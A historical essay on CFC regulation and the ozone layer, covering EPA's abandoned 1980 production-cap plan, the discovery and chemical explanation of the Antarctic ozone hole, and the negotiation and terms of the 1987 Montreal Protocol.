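EPA published a formal notice of its plan on 7 October 1980. The law professor Robert Rabin, who had been a fellow at the agency in 1979 and 1980, explained its reasoning the following spring in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*. EPA considered waiting, freezing production or cutting it deeply. It rejected waiting because foreign producers would conclude that the Americans were not really worried. It rejected deep cuts because the United States accounted for only about a third of world emissions. EPA calculated that if the United States cut its emissions by 70 percent and nobody else acted, the eventual ozone loss would be 26 percent instead of 32 percent. Other countries might also take the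 American cuts as an excuse to relax. EPA therefore proposed to freeze production at once and cut it substantially when other producing countries took corresponding steps.

To enforce the freeze, EPA favoured permits that companies could trade:

1. EPA would fix the total quantity of CFCs for the country.
2. It would issue permits adding up to that total, measured in pounds and weighted by how much chlorine each chemical contained.
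3. Companies could buy and sell the permits, so the price of CFCs would rise until some users switched to something else.

Limiting the total quantity of CFCs spared officials from deciding which products were essential, as the FDA had to do with dry shampoo and sterile lubricant. The limit would probably also be cheap to enforce, because only five American companies made CFCs and inspectors could check their sales records. RAND found that the alternative, a set of technical standards for each industry, would cost about twice as much for the same reduction. Standards would also only slow the growth in use, because they could not cover some of the biggest uses, such as car air conditioners and building insulation. Morone and Woodhouse note that a limit on total quantity was unusual at the time. Regulators normally restricted the harm from each unit of an activity, such as the exhaust from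 each car, and let the number of units grow.

The harder question was who would get the permits. Morone and Woodhouse describe the plan as an auction, but Rabin says that EPA left open whether to auction the permits or give them away. Both options had drawbacks. Even under a modest limit, RAND expected an auction to move more than $1.5 billion from CFC users to the government over ten years. If EPA gave the permits to producers, the producers would collect the extra money instead. If it gave them to users, it would have to judge the claims of thousands of companies.

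These sums were much larger than the cost to the economy as a whole. RAND's Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that capping production at the 1980 level would cost the country between $275 million and $342 million over the decade. The lower figure assumed that companies started conserving CFCs early. But a company that used CFCs would care about its whole bill, including the part that only transferred money to someone else, so the permit system, though efficient, gave a great many companies a reason to fight it.

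### How the plan ended

EPA received some two thousand formal complaints, many from members of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about five hundred corporations. In July 1981, according to NJIT, Washington held hearings on protecting small businesses. The Carter administration had issued the notice in its last months, but by the time of the hearings the Reagan administration was in office and wanted fewer regulations.

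In March 1982 EPA announced that it would soon propose the cap, with production limited to the 1981 level, but no proposal followed. The 1981 baseline was two years later than the one Blum had offered in Oslo.

EPA later gave two main reasons why the problem had come to seem less urgent. In newer models, other gases offset some of the damage, and world CFC use was roughly constant in the early 1980s, partly because of a weak economy and partly because some other countries had cut their use in aerosols. Both reasons are true, but they do not fully explain the outcome. The estimate of 2 to 4 percent appeared only after the plan had lapsed, and the 1982 estimate was about as high as the 1976 estimate that the FDA and EPA had considered sufficient reason to start phasing out spray cans. The cost of acting had changed more, because refrigerators and electronics factories mostly lacked the cheap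 alternatives available for spray cans.

Defenders of the delay could reasonably argue that a freeze by one country would have done little for the ozone layer directly, and that the best estimates of ozone loss were falling. A government that promises to revise its precautions as it learns more should respond to good news as well as bad. But the good news concerned the central estimate, while the case for a freeze rested on the possibility of much larger losses and on how long any mistake would last. The early 1980s were also a convenient time for a freeze because sales were flat, which is when a freeze costs least.

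### Substitutes and sales

Without the cap, companies had little reason to develop replacements. DuPont and other producers had been looking for them since the mid-1970s, but they wound down most of this work in the early 1980s, when regulation no longer seemed likely. The candidates cost more to make than CFCs, and few customers would pay extra for them while CFCs were legal and plentiful. A cap would have changed this by making CFCs scarce. Encouraging replacements would probably have done more good than the cap's direct cut in emissions, since a replacement developed in America could be sold anywhere. New chemicals need years of safety testing, so companies could not quickly make up the lost time once governments became interested in regulation again.

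Flat sales were a misleading guide to the danger, because CFCs were still accumulating. From 1978 to 1985 the concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air rose about 5 percent a year, or some 40 percent in total. The concentration of CFC-113, a solvent used to clean electronics, was growing about twice as fast.

CFC sales then rose too. Richard Benedick, who later became the chief American negotiator on ozone, recalls that businesses found new uses for CFCs in thousands of products during the 1980s, which led powerful interests to oppose controls. Some of the new demand was for products no more essential than hairspray, such as the moulded foam seat cushions that Morone and Woodhouse mention. The aerosol ban had eliminated nearly half of American CFC consumption, but at the 7 percent annual growth that RAND forecast, other uses would replace the lost consumption in about ten years. By December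 1987, EPA reported that total production had passed its pre-1974 level.

### A lawsuit and a treaty without limits

The NRDC, which had campaigned against CFC sprays in the 1970s, sued EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs under the Clean Air Act. Morone and Woodhouse connect the suit to new calculations by Harvard scientists, which showed ozone loss rising in proportion to chlorine up to a certain concentration and accelerating beyond it. If CFC use kept growing, the eventual loss could reach about 15 percent, close to Molina and Rowland's 1974 estimate.

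EPA settled. The final schedule gave it until 1 December 1987 to propose rules or explain why it would not, and until 1 August 1988 to take final action. In January 1986 the agency published a plan for workshops, a new risk assessment and a new decision on controls. The settlement did not require EPA to restrict anything, but the agency could no longer drop the matter without giving a reason, as it had dropped the cap.

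International negotiations were just as slow. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) traces them to a 1980 meeting in Oslo, where like-minded countries decided to push for a treaty. A working group under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began drafting in January 1982 but could not agree on controls. Each side wanted the measure it had already taken at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries favoured a ban on CFC sprays, and the European Community a limit on production capacity, which its factories could meet without cutting production.

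The compromise was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments signed in March 1985. It is a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets goals and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Its members promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information, but they did not have to make any reductions. The Soviet Union agreed for the first time to disclose how much CFC it used.

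The convention was still useful. The Toronto Group, made up of delegates from Canada, the United States and several Nordic countries, proposed an accompanying resolution calling for negotiations on a protocol, and governments agreed to meet in 1987 to consider formal controls. When British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the signing, governments already had a forum and a date for those talks.

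### Morone and Woodhouse's verdict

Morone and Woodhouse first published their judgement of this record in 1986, when the stall was recent and the ozone hole was still unexplained. They approved of the general approach, including the use of the aerosol ban to buy time. They knew that the estimates had risen again in 1984 and 1985, but they wrote that the ozone threat had not materialised as people expected in the mid-1970s. They also doubted that governments would act together. They argued that powerful groups would insist on waiting for more certainty, and that no institution was strong enough to make countries and companies consider the whole planet.

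The first of these judgements now looks half right. The ban gave scientists time, which they used to measure reaction rates, test their models against balloon data and discover how other gases interfered. But governments and companies did little to prepare for bad findings. They had no limits ready to tighten, and the search for substitutes had largely stopped. In terms of Morone and Woodhouse's recommended scheme, regulators had taken precautions and scientists had learned, but nobody revised the precautions as CFC use grew.

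The view that the threat might be smaller than feared turned out to be wrong. Modeling could not have corrected it, because no model had predicted anything like the severe losses over Antarctica. The pessimism about international action lasted only until September 1987, when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick writes that even during the negotiations of 1986 and 1987, few observers believed governments could agree on strong controls. Morone and Woodhouse accurately described the obstacles, all of which were visible in the five years after Oslo, but wrongly assumed that they would remain decisive.

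Their criticisms have held up better than their forecasts. They were right that growth in use was the critical variable and that officials were not watching it closely enough. They also noticed that public concern faded while the list of threats grew to include the solvent methyl chloroform and halons, bromine-containing chemicals used in fire extinguishers. They warned that hoping for a more comforting report next year could postpone a decision indefinitely, which fairly describes what happened from 1982 to 1984.

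They also suggested that more caution might have been warranted from the start, because CFCs take so long to break down. By modern estimates of their lifetimes, about 45 percent of the CFC-11 and two-thirds of the CFC-12 emitted in 1985 is still in the air.

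## The discovery and explanation of the Antarctic ozone hole

On 16 May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported in the journal *Nature* that about a third of the springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had disappeared. Most of the loss had happened since the late 1970s, and no model had predicted it. Researchers needed almost three more years to establish that man-made chlorine was the main cause, and by then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

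### The Halley record

British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay and at Argentine Islands, a station farther north, since 1957, when nobody suspected CFCs of harming it. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, the monitoring dates from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of observations in 1957 and 1958.

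The stations used Dobson spectrophotometers, which compare the strength of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength of each pair strongly and the other weakly, so the difference shows how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists express the result in Dobson units, and a typical amount, 300 units, would form a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, had checked the old readings for consistency, and in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) he corrected mismatched calibration constants and recalculated both records.

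In the late 1950s and 1960s, October ozone over Halley was usually around 300 units. It dropped quickly after the late 1970s and fell below 200 for the first time in 1983, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt at RealClimate. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* reports that by 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The decline over the Argentine Islands was smaller.

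Farman at first suspected a faulty instrument and had it replaced. He also assumed that NASA's satellites would have detected a real ozone loss. Jonathan Shanklin, his junior colleague, recalls in a RealClimate comment being the first to plot the lowest spring ozone values over many years, and says the plot convinced Farman. Full details from Halley usually took over a year to reach Cambridge because they came by ship.

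In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin noted that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they looked for a chemical cause. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the cold and the chlorine, but other researchers worked out most of the chemistry.

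Some people have argued that the hole is natural, citing a French station, Dumont d'Urville, that reported only 110 to 120 units in the spring of 1958. NOAA explains that these readings came from a photographic method. The Dobson instruments at Halley and the South Pole showed no such loss in that period, with spring values of around 280 units.

### Why no model had predicted it

Most forecasts came from models of a single column of air at 30 degrees north. Farman and colleagues complained that people often treated the results as global estimates. The models predicted that total ozone would change little for at least another decade. NASA's Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected total ozone to fall by about 1 percent per decade and expected to see the effect first at around 40 kilometres up, where ozone varies little naturally.

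The chlorine cycle in these models could not have destroyed much ozone over Antarctica anyway. It needs free oxygen atoms, and the weak sunlight of early spring makes few of them in the lower stratosphere. Most of the free chlorine there also ends up in hydrochloric acid (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), called reservoirs, which do not attack ozone. The models included only reactions between gases, which left most of the chlorine in the reservoirs. Refining the reaction rates had moved the forecasts up and down since 1976, but it could not have led chemists to the hole.

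Some chemists had already seen the missing reaction while passing gases through glass tubes to measure reaction speeds. Certain chlorine compounds reacted on the glass. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon recalls that researchers dismissed this as a laboratory nuisance because they assumed the stratosphere had no surfaces. Yet polar explorers had described stratospheric clouds more than a century earlier.

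### What happened to the satellite readings

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had measured ozone over Antarctica since late 1978. According to a popular story, its software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole only after British scientists had reported it. The German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim took the story as a warning about statistical methods that suppress unusual values, and he asked NASA whether it was true. Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, replied in a letter that Pukelsheim published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). McPeters attributed the story to a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview.

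The software flagged suspicious readings but did not delete them. It estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles covering totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. Estimates far outside this range were unreliable, so the software flagged totals below 180.

Bhartia and McPeters explain that slow computers kept the team about nine months behind, and that it did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. The number of flags over Antarctica then jumped. The team ruled out a satellite malfunction and compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground data it had, from the American station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. Nobody yet knew that the station's observers had used the wrong wavelengths.

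The Halley readings could have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the world ozone archive in Canada. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA balloon group to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellites confirmed them. A manager passed the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that the satellite team saw it. In October 1984, the South Pole station sent the team new readings, which agreed with the satellite data. That December, the team submitted a summary to a conference to be held in Prague. Pawan Bhartia showed the first map of the continent-sized hole there in August 1985.

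Farman was unimpressed by NASA's defence. In an interview quoted at RealClimate, he said that the software had flagged about 70 percent of the October readings while "no-one was looking at it". The December summary shows that somebody was looking five months before his paper appeared, and Farman himself thought NASA had known since about January 1985. But he had a point about how little effort went into examining the data. The October readings between 70 and 80 degrees south, published by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, had been falling for years:

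| October | Lowest value (Dobson units) | Average (Dobson units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 237 | 337 |
| 1979 | 235 | 333 |
| 1980 | 212 | 270 |
| 1981 | 206 | 266 |
| 1982 | 186 | 283 |
| 1983 | 166 | 245 |
| 1984 | 162 | 240 |

A limit of 180 units could not detect this decline before 1983, because it tested each reading separately. A graph of the yearly values, like the one Shanklin drew, might have led the team to suspect a decline two or three years earlier. In the team's defence, its instruments were deteriorating, and an international panel had judged them unfit to track the small changes that the models predicted.

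At a conference in Greece in 1984, Shigeru Chubachi reported very low ozone over Japan's Syowa station. According to a reader's comment at RealClimate, other participants told him to check his calibration.

### Three explanations

Scientists soon proposed three kinds of explanation for the hole. Each made different predictions about which other gases they should find inside it.

The first explanation was that chlorine from CFCs, with help from bromine, was destroying the ozone. If so, the air would contain much more chlorine monoxide than normal and less hydrochloric acid, because chlorine would have been released from its reservoir compounds. There would also have to be little nitrogen dioxide, which converts chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate.

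Some meteorologists thought air movements caused the ozone hole. Ozone forms mainly over the tropics, and winds carry it towards the poles and downward. If the spring air over Antarctica had begun to rise instead, it would have replaced ozone-rich air with ozone-poor air from below. Hartmann and colleagues calculated that a rise of about 5 kilometres during September would be enough. That is about 2 millimetres a second, too slow to measure directly. But rising air would also carry up nitrous oxide and intact CFCs, which are more plentiful lower down, so these gases should increase as ozone fell.

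Several observations supported this proposal. The losses occurred between about 12 and 24 kilometres up, where winds normally control the amount of ozone. Until 1982, ozone had also increased in a ring around Antarctica each spring while it fell over the continent, as if it had simply moved. The Antarctic stratosphere had become colder in October and November too, which suggested a change in circulation. But ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight, so the loss of ozone could itself explain much of the cooling.

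The third explanation was solar activity, which had peaked in 1979 and produces nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. If these gases sank into the polar stratosphere, they could destroy ozone there. The theory predicted high levels of nitrogen oxides and a hole that came and went with the solar cycle. Shanklin thought the Halley record should have ruled this out immediately, because it covered more than one cycle and showed no earlier hole.

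### Reactions on polar clouds

In 1986 Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues published a solution to the problem with the chlorine explanation. Solomon had tried to produce a hole in her computer model with nitrogen compounds and with changes in air movement, but neither worked. She then remembered the reactions on the glass tubes and added them to the model as reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Ozone over Antarctica in the model fell by around 30 percent.

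With later corrections, the process works as follows:

1. During the dark winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and isolate the air inside, which becomes extremely cold. Below about −78°C, nitric acid and water freeze into cloud particles. At around −84°C, larger ice particles form.
2. The two chlorine reservoirs react on the particles: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, but the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice.
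3. The largest particles sink by about 2 kilometres a week and take the nitric acid with them. This removes nitrogen that could otherwise have returned the chlorine to a reservoir.
4. When the Sun comes back at the end of winter, even its weak light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms. These attack ozone as usual and become chlorine monoxide (ClO).
5. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join to form Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks this apart, which releases both chlorine atoms and an ordinary oxygen molecule, and the cycle starts again.

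Each round of the last two steps turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen without requiring free oxygen atoms. The process slows when spring warmth evaporates the clouds and nitrogen compounds return. The hole is much worse in the south because the Arctic stratosphere is nearly 10 degrees warmer on average, and its more disturbed winds often break up the isolated winter air before the Sun returns.

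Solomon thought that in the last step chlorine monoxide would react with hydroperoxyl (HO₂), but that reaction is too slow to be the main route. In 1987, Mario Molina and Luisa Molina proposed that chlorine monoxide reacts with itself. A third route, through bromine, accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the ozone loss at the altitudes where aircraft later measured it. This gave regulators a reason to worry about halons, which contain bromine, as well as CFCs.

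The cloud reactions could also explain why the hole had appeared so abruptly. Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about 15 years, which did not seem enough to halve the ozone. Steven Wofsy and colleagues suggested that there was a threshold. Each molecule of hydrochloric acid that reacts on a cloud eventually uses up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide, as the freed chlorine returns to chlorine nitrate. While there are enough nitrogen oxides, nearly all the chlorine returns to a reservoir. Once the amount of hydrochloric acid exceeds half the amount of nitrogen oxides, the nitrogen oxides run out first, and the remaining chlorine can destroy ozone. Hartmann and colleagues called this a qualitative explanation, since nobody had yet modelled the previous twenty years quantitatively. If it is right, CFCs could accumulate for decades with almost no visible effect on Antarctic ozone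 and then cause heavy losses within a few years.

### The expeditions of 1986 and 1987

Solomon flew to McMurdo, an American station in Antarctica, in August 1986 with an expedition that NASA's Robert Watson had helped organise. Her group used mirrors on a roof to direct moonlight into an instrument that recorded which colours gases in the air had absorbed. They found about a hundred times as much chlorine dioxide as ordinary chemistry would produce. This gas forms when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide, so it was indirect evidence of active chlorine. Another group detected high levels of chlorine monoxide itself from its microwave emissions. Hydrochloric acid and nitrogen dioxide were scarce.

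These results fitted the chlorine explanation and contradicted the solar one. But they did not show that chlorine was destroying the ozone, because ground instruments could not track the two gases in detail through the same air. Solomon says she was careful not to announce a cause too early.

In August 1987 more than 100 scientists went to the far south, according to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*. A NASA ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, flew 12 missions from Punta Arenas in southern Chile between 17 August and 22 September. According to *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, the plane flew south at about 18 kilometres to 72 degrees south, descended quickly to 13 kilometres, then turned north and climbed again for the trip home. A larger NASA aircraft, a DC-8, flew lower and measured the air above it.

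Chlorine monoxide rose from about 10 parts per trillion near 55 degrees south to about 50 at 60 degrees, then far more steeply farther south, inside the isolated polar air. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, report about 800 parts per trillion there in late August, when only around 15 percent of the ozone had gone, so the chlorine was in place before most of the loss.

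The relation between the two gases then reversed. In August, ozone tended to be higher where chlorine monoxide was higher, but by mid-September ozone dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose, usually both across the edge of the polar air and in small patches within it. This pattern developed over a few weeks, as ozone fell, which is what one would expect if chlorine was destroying it. The same pattern on a single flight would have been weaker evidence, because the plane could simply have crossed between two different kinds of air.

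The other measurements made the rival explanations unlikely. Nitrous oxide, CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed roughly steady during September while ozone fell sharply, so rising air could not account for most of the loss. Nitrogen compounds totalled 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the affected region and 8 to 12 outside, the opposite of what the solar theory required. By October, ozone between about 15 and 20 kilometres up was more than 95 percent below its August level.

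The measured chlorine monoxide could explain the speed of the ozone loss only if sunlight splits Cl₂O₂ in a way that frees both chlorine atoms, and laboratory tests had not yet settled whether it does. It was also unclear why there was less chlorine monoxide than expected at lower altitudes, where ozone was falling too. The reactions still depended on weather to produce the cold, isolated air in which they could happen.

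### The Ozone Trends Panel

In 1985 a report based on Nimbus-7 data suggested that total ozone was also falling worldwide, by about 1 percent a year. In October 1986 NASA and several partners, including NOAA and the World Meteorological Organization, set up the Ozone Trends Panel to check this claim and the Antarctic one. Watson chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. They reanalysed nearly all the original measurements instead of relying on published papers.

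The panel announced its findings in March 1988. Watson's *Introduction* to the full report states that the evidence "strongly indicates that manmade chlorine species are primarily responsible" for the ozone loss over Antarctica. The panel rejected the claim of a 1 percent annual decline worldwide. A plate that reflected sunlight into the satellite's instruments had deteriorated, and the earlier analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how fast. The satellite's data had correctly shown a loss over Antarctica but had led to an exaggerated estimate of the worldwide decline, which makes the NASA team's caution in 1984 easier to understand.

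Ground stations showed a smaller loss outside Antarctica. Between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of Europe and the United States, average ozone fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986, after the panel allowed for natural cycles. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent, while most models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 percent. The panel said more cautiously that CFCs and other gases might explain this loss "wholly, or in part".

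The result partly vindicates W. J. Hill and colleagues, who had hoped to find small losses in the ozone records, but it came ten years after the FDA refused to wait for such a result.

### The order of events

Popular accounts often place the proof before the treaty. The New York Times' *The World Solved the Ozone Problem. It Can Solve Climate Change* (2019), for example, describes the discovery of the hole, then NASA's confirmation that CFCs were involved, and then the Protocol as the result. The dates are less tidy:

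| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
| October 1983 | October ozone at Halley falls below 200 Dobson units |
| Mid-1984 | NASA's team notices the flagged readings |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the Antarctic loss |
| August 1985 | Bhartia shows the first satellite map of the hole |
| August–October 1986 | The McMurdo expedition finds active chlorine |
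| 17 August 1987 | The ER-2 flights begin |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 22 September 1987 | The last ER-2 flight in the series |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports |
| May 1988 | Scientists present the full 1987 results in Colorado |

Governments signed the Protocol six days before the last flight. They knew about the hole and the 1986 measurements, but the strongest evidence of its cause was still coming in. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Bhartia told Hansen (2012) that the discovery ultimately led to the Protocol. Six years later, he and McPeters wrote that it had arguably not influenced the signing directly.

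### A late warning from an old record

The ozone hole came late as feedback for a policy of trial and error. By 1987, about half of the ozone over parts of Antarctica was disappearing each October, and the CFCs already in the air were certain to keep causing losses for decades. The harm to people was limited mainly by geography because, as Bhartia pointed out, the worst losses lasted about two months a year over a continent with almost no people. If the same chemistry had occurred over a populated region, people would have been in much more danger by the time the forecasts proved wrong.

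The warning also came from measurements that nobody had designed to provide it. Scientists testing the CFC theory had good reasons to watch the air 40 kilometres up, but monitoring only that altitude would have missed the hole, which was in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica and mostly in one season. Staff at Halley detected it because they had measured all the ozone overhead, year after year, since before the theory existed. Bhartia likewise describes the first satellite measurements, in 1970, as curiosity-driven research.

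Schmidt argues that the American or Japanese researchers would soon have found the hole if Farman's group had not. This seems right, and it makes the discovery look less like one station's luck. But all of these groups depended on long-running observations, and the mistake at the South Pole shows how easily they could go wrong by relying on a single source. Such programmes were also easy to cut. Benedick recalls that the British government, which then opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped funding its ozone scientists in Antarctica in 1985. American chemical manufacturers, who also opposed controls, paid instead because they wanted the question settled so that they could plan.

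## The Montreal Protocol of 1987

Formal talks on binding limits opened in December 1986, and nine months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries that joined had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then halve it by the late 1990s. They also had to freeze their use of three halons. The halving was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed a 95 percent cut, and the European Community, which had offered only a freeze. The negotiators also agreed on a procedure for changing the limits as scientists learned more.

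### The opposing sides

Canada, Norway, Finland and New Zealand supported the American call for strict controls. They stressed that some CFCs last a century or more, so waiting would make later cuts more expensive. The twelve-member European Community led the opposition, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted controls. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, names France, Italy and Britain as the most cautious Community members. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries.

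Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that company executives often served on European delegations. His team came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and hardly neutral, but the European position is difficult to explain by national costs alone. European companies still used large amounts of CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap. The Americans had already made those easy cuts, so a further 50 percent cut should have been harder for them.

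The Community was also divided. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, thinks it gave up its resistance partly because the Greens had won seats in the West German parliament. The way the Community drafted its positions also helped. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' meetings wrote the drafts. When Britain was not one of the three, the committee could support stricter limits, although Britain could still block them in the full group.

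Most developing countries paid little attention at first. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, did much to bring the sides together. According to the Stimson Center, he held closed-door discussions with the most difficult delegates, then made his own proposals based on what they had told him.

### Why American companies accepted limits

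In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, whose members had helped defeat EPA's production cap a few years earlier, announced that it would accept international controls. DuPont also supported an international freeze, calling it a justified precaution while still saying that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. In the 1970s DuPont had conditionally pledged to halt production entirely. A freeze was a smaller step, but the company now supported it without waiting for the data.

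Sunstein says the reasons for the change remain unclear. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes, and Sunstein gives progress on substitutes as the apparent cause. This explanation seems overstated. DuPont had wound down most of its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, and Benedick says the 1987 targets were at first beyond the best available technology. More likely, DuPont knew which chemicals were promising but needed limits on CFCs to create a market for them, and American companies expected to compete well in that market.

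The companies also had reason to fear limits that applied only to them. The NRDC settlement had set a deadline for EPA to decide on new American rules. If the United States restricted CFCs alone, European producers could take over the lost sales abroad. DuPont warned that participation had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries outside the agreement. Grundmann stresses that American manufacturers wanted to compete on equal terms with Europeans.

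The decision was probably also easier because CFCs were not especially profitable and defending them was bad for a company's reputation. Meanwhile, the science was becoming harder to dismiss. About 150 scientists from several countries had just completed *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, which concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses.

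### The dispute in Washington

American industry had accepted controls before the government agreed on how strict they should be. EPA and the State Department wanted deep cuts. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical, and some officials would accept a freeze but no reductions. In the spring of 1987, opponents within the administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick removed as chief negotiator. He recalls that they played down the danger and suggested people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses.

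Scientists, the press and Congress ridiculed the suggestion. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least 50 percent, and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The Alliance and its members stayed out of the campaign against the treaty, so the opponents lacked the constituency they might have claimed to represent.

A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers also weakened the case against cuts. It found that preventing future deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than either EPA or industry estimated controls would cost. In his book *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick called the study "a major break". Reagan then personally confirmed that the United States would seek strong controls.

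Grundmann objects to accounts that make Reagan the hero of the Montreal Protocol. In his view, a coalition of scientists and officials at EPA, NASA, NOAA, UNEP and the State Department brought about the treaty despite the president's long resistance. That view fits the record for most of the decade, since the administration had let EPA's production cap lapse. But Reagan chose not to side with the sceptics in 1987.

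### What the treaty required

Delegates from more than sixty countries, over half of them developing, met in Montreal from 8 September. The text they agreed on, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers eight chemicals in two groups. Each has a weight for how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11:

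| Group | Chemical | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | CFC-11 | 1.0 |
| | CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| | CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| Halons | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |

A country multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its weight and adds up the results for each group. The limits apply to these totals. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its total is 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000, and a 20 percent cut means removing 2,800. It could give up 2,800 tonnes of CFC-12, 3,500 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each. As with the permits EPA had considered in 1980, countries did not have to agree on which products were essential. A country could not, however, make up for excess CFCs by using less halon.

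The limits tightened on fixed dates:

| Chemicals | Limit, as a share of 1986 | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 100 percent | 1 July 1989 |
| CFCs | 80 percent | 1 July 1993 |
| CFCs | 50 percent | 1 July 1998 |
| Halons | 100 percent | 1 January 1992 |

The protocol's limits applied separately to production and to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, a comparison of the ozone and climate agreements, the economist Barrett (2008) explains that if a treaty limits only production, a member can close its factories and import the same chemicals from a country that has not joined. Limiting consumption as well prevents this.

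The negotiators made several concessions to get agreement. Producers could exceed the production limits by 10 percent of their 1986 output, rising to 15 percent in the last stage, to supply developing countries or to let one country's factories replace another's. A producer could therefore still make 65 percent of its 1986 amount in 1998. Countries with CFC plants already under construction could, within limits, add the plants' output to their 1986 baseline. Members of the European Community could meet the consumption limits jointly.

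Developing countries received the largest concession. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 percent of its CFCs. The treaty let a developing country delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person and stayed below that level. This limit was generous, since a country of a billion people could have used up to 300,000 weighted tonnes a year, more than the CFCs released by all American spray cans in 1973. The richer members promised to help with technology and aid, but the 1987 treaty set no amounts, and governments created a fund only later.

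### How governments could change the limits

The Protocol required its members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they had to appoint panels of experts on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The preamble gives the final objective as eliminating these chemicals "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge", taking technical and economic considerations into account.

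One of the two ways members could act on the experts' findings was through an adjustment, which changes the schedule or the weights for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Someone must propose it at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it, if that majority accounts for at least half of the members' total consumption. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

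Members also need a two-thirds vote to add new chemicals, but the consumption test does not apply. They use the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the adjustments that members made in Copenhagen applied to all of them from September 1993, while an amendment they had adopted in London in 1990 bound only the 65 that had ratified it at the time.

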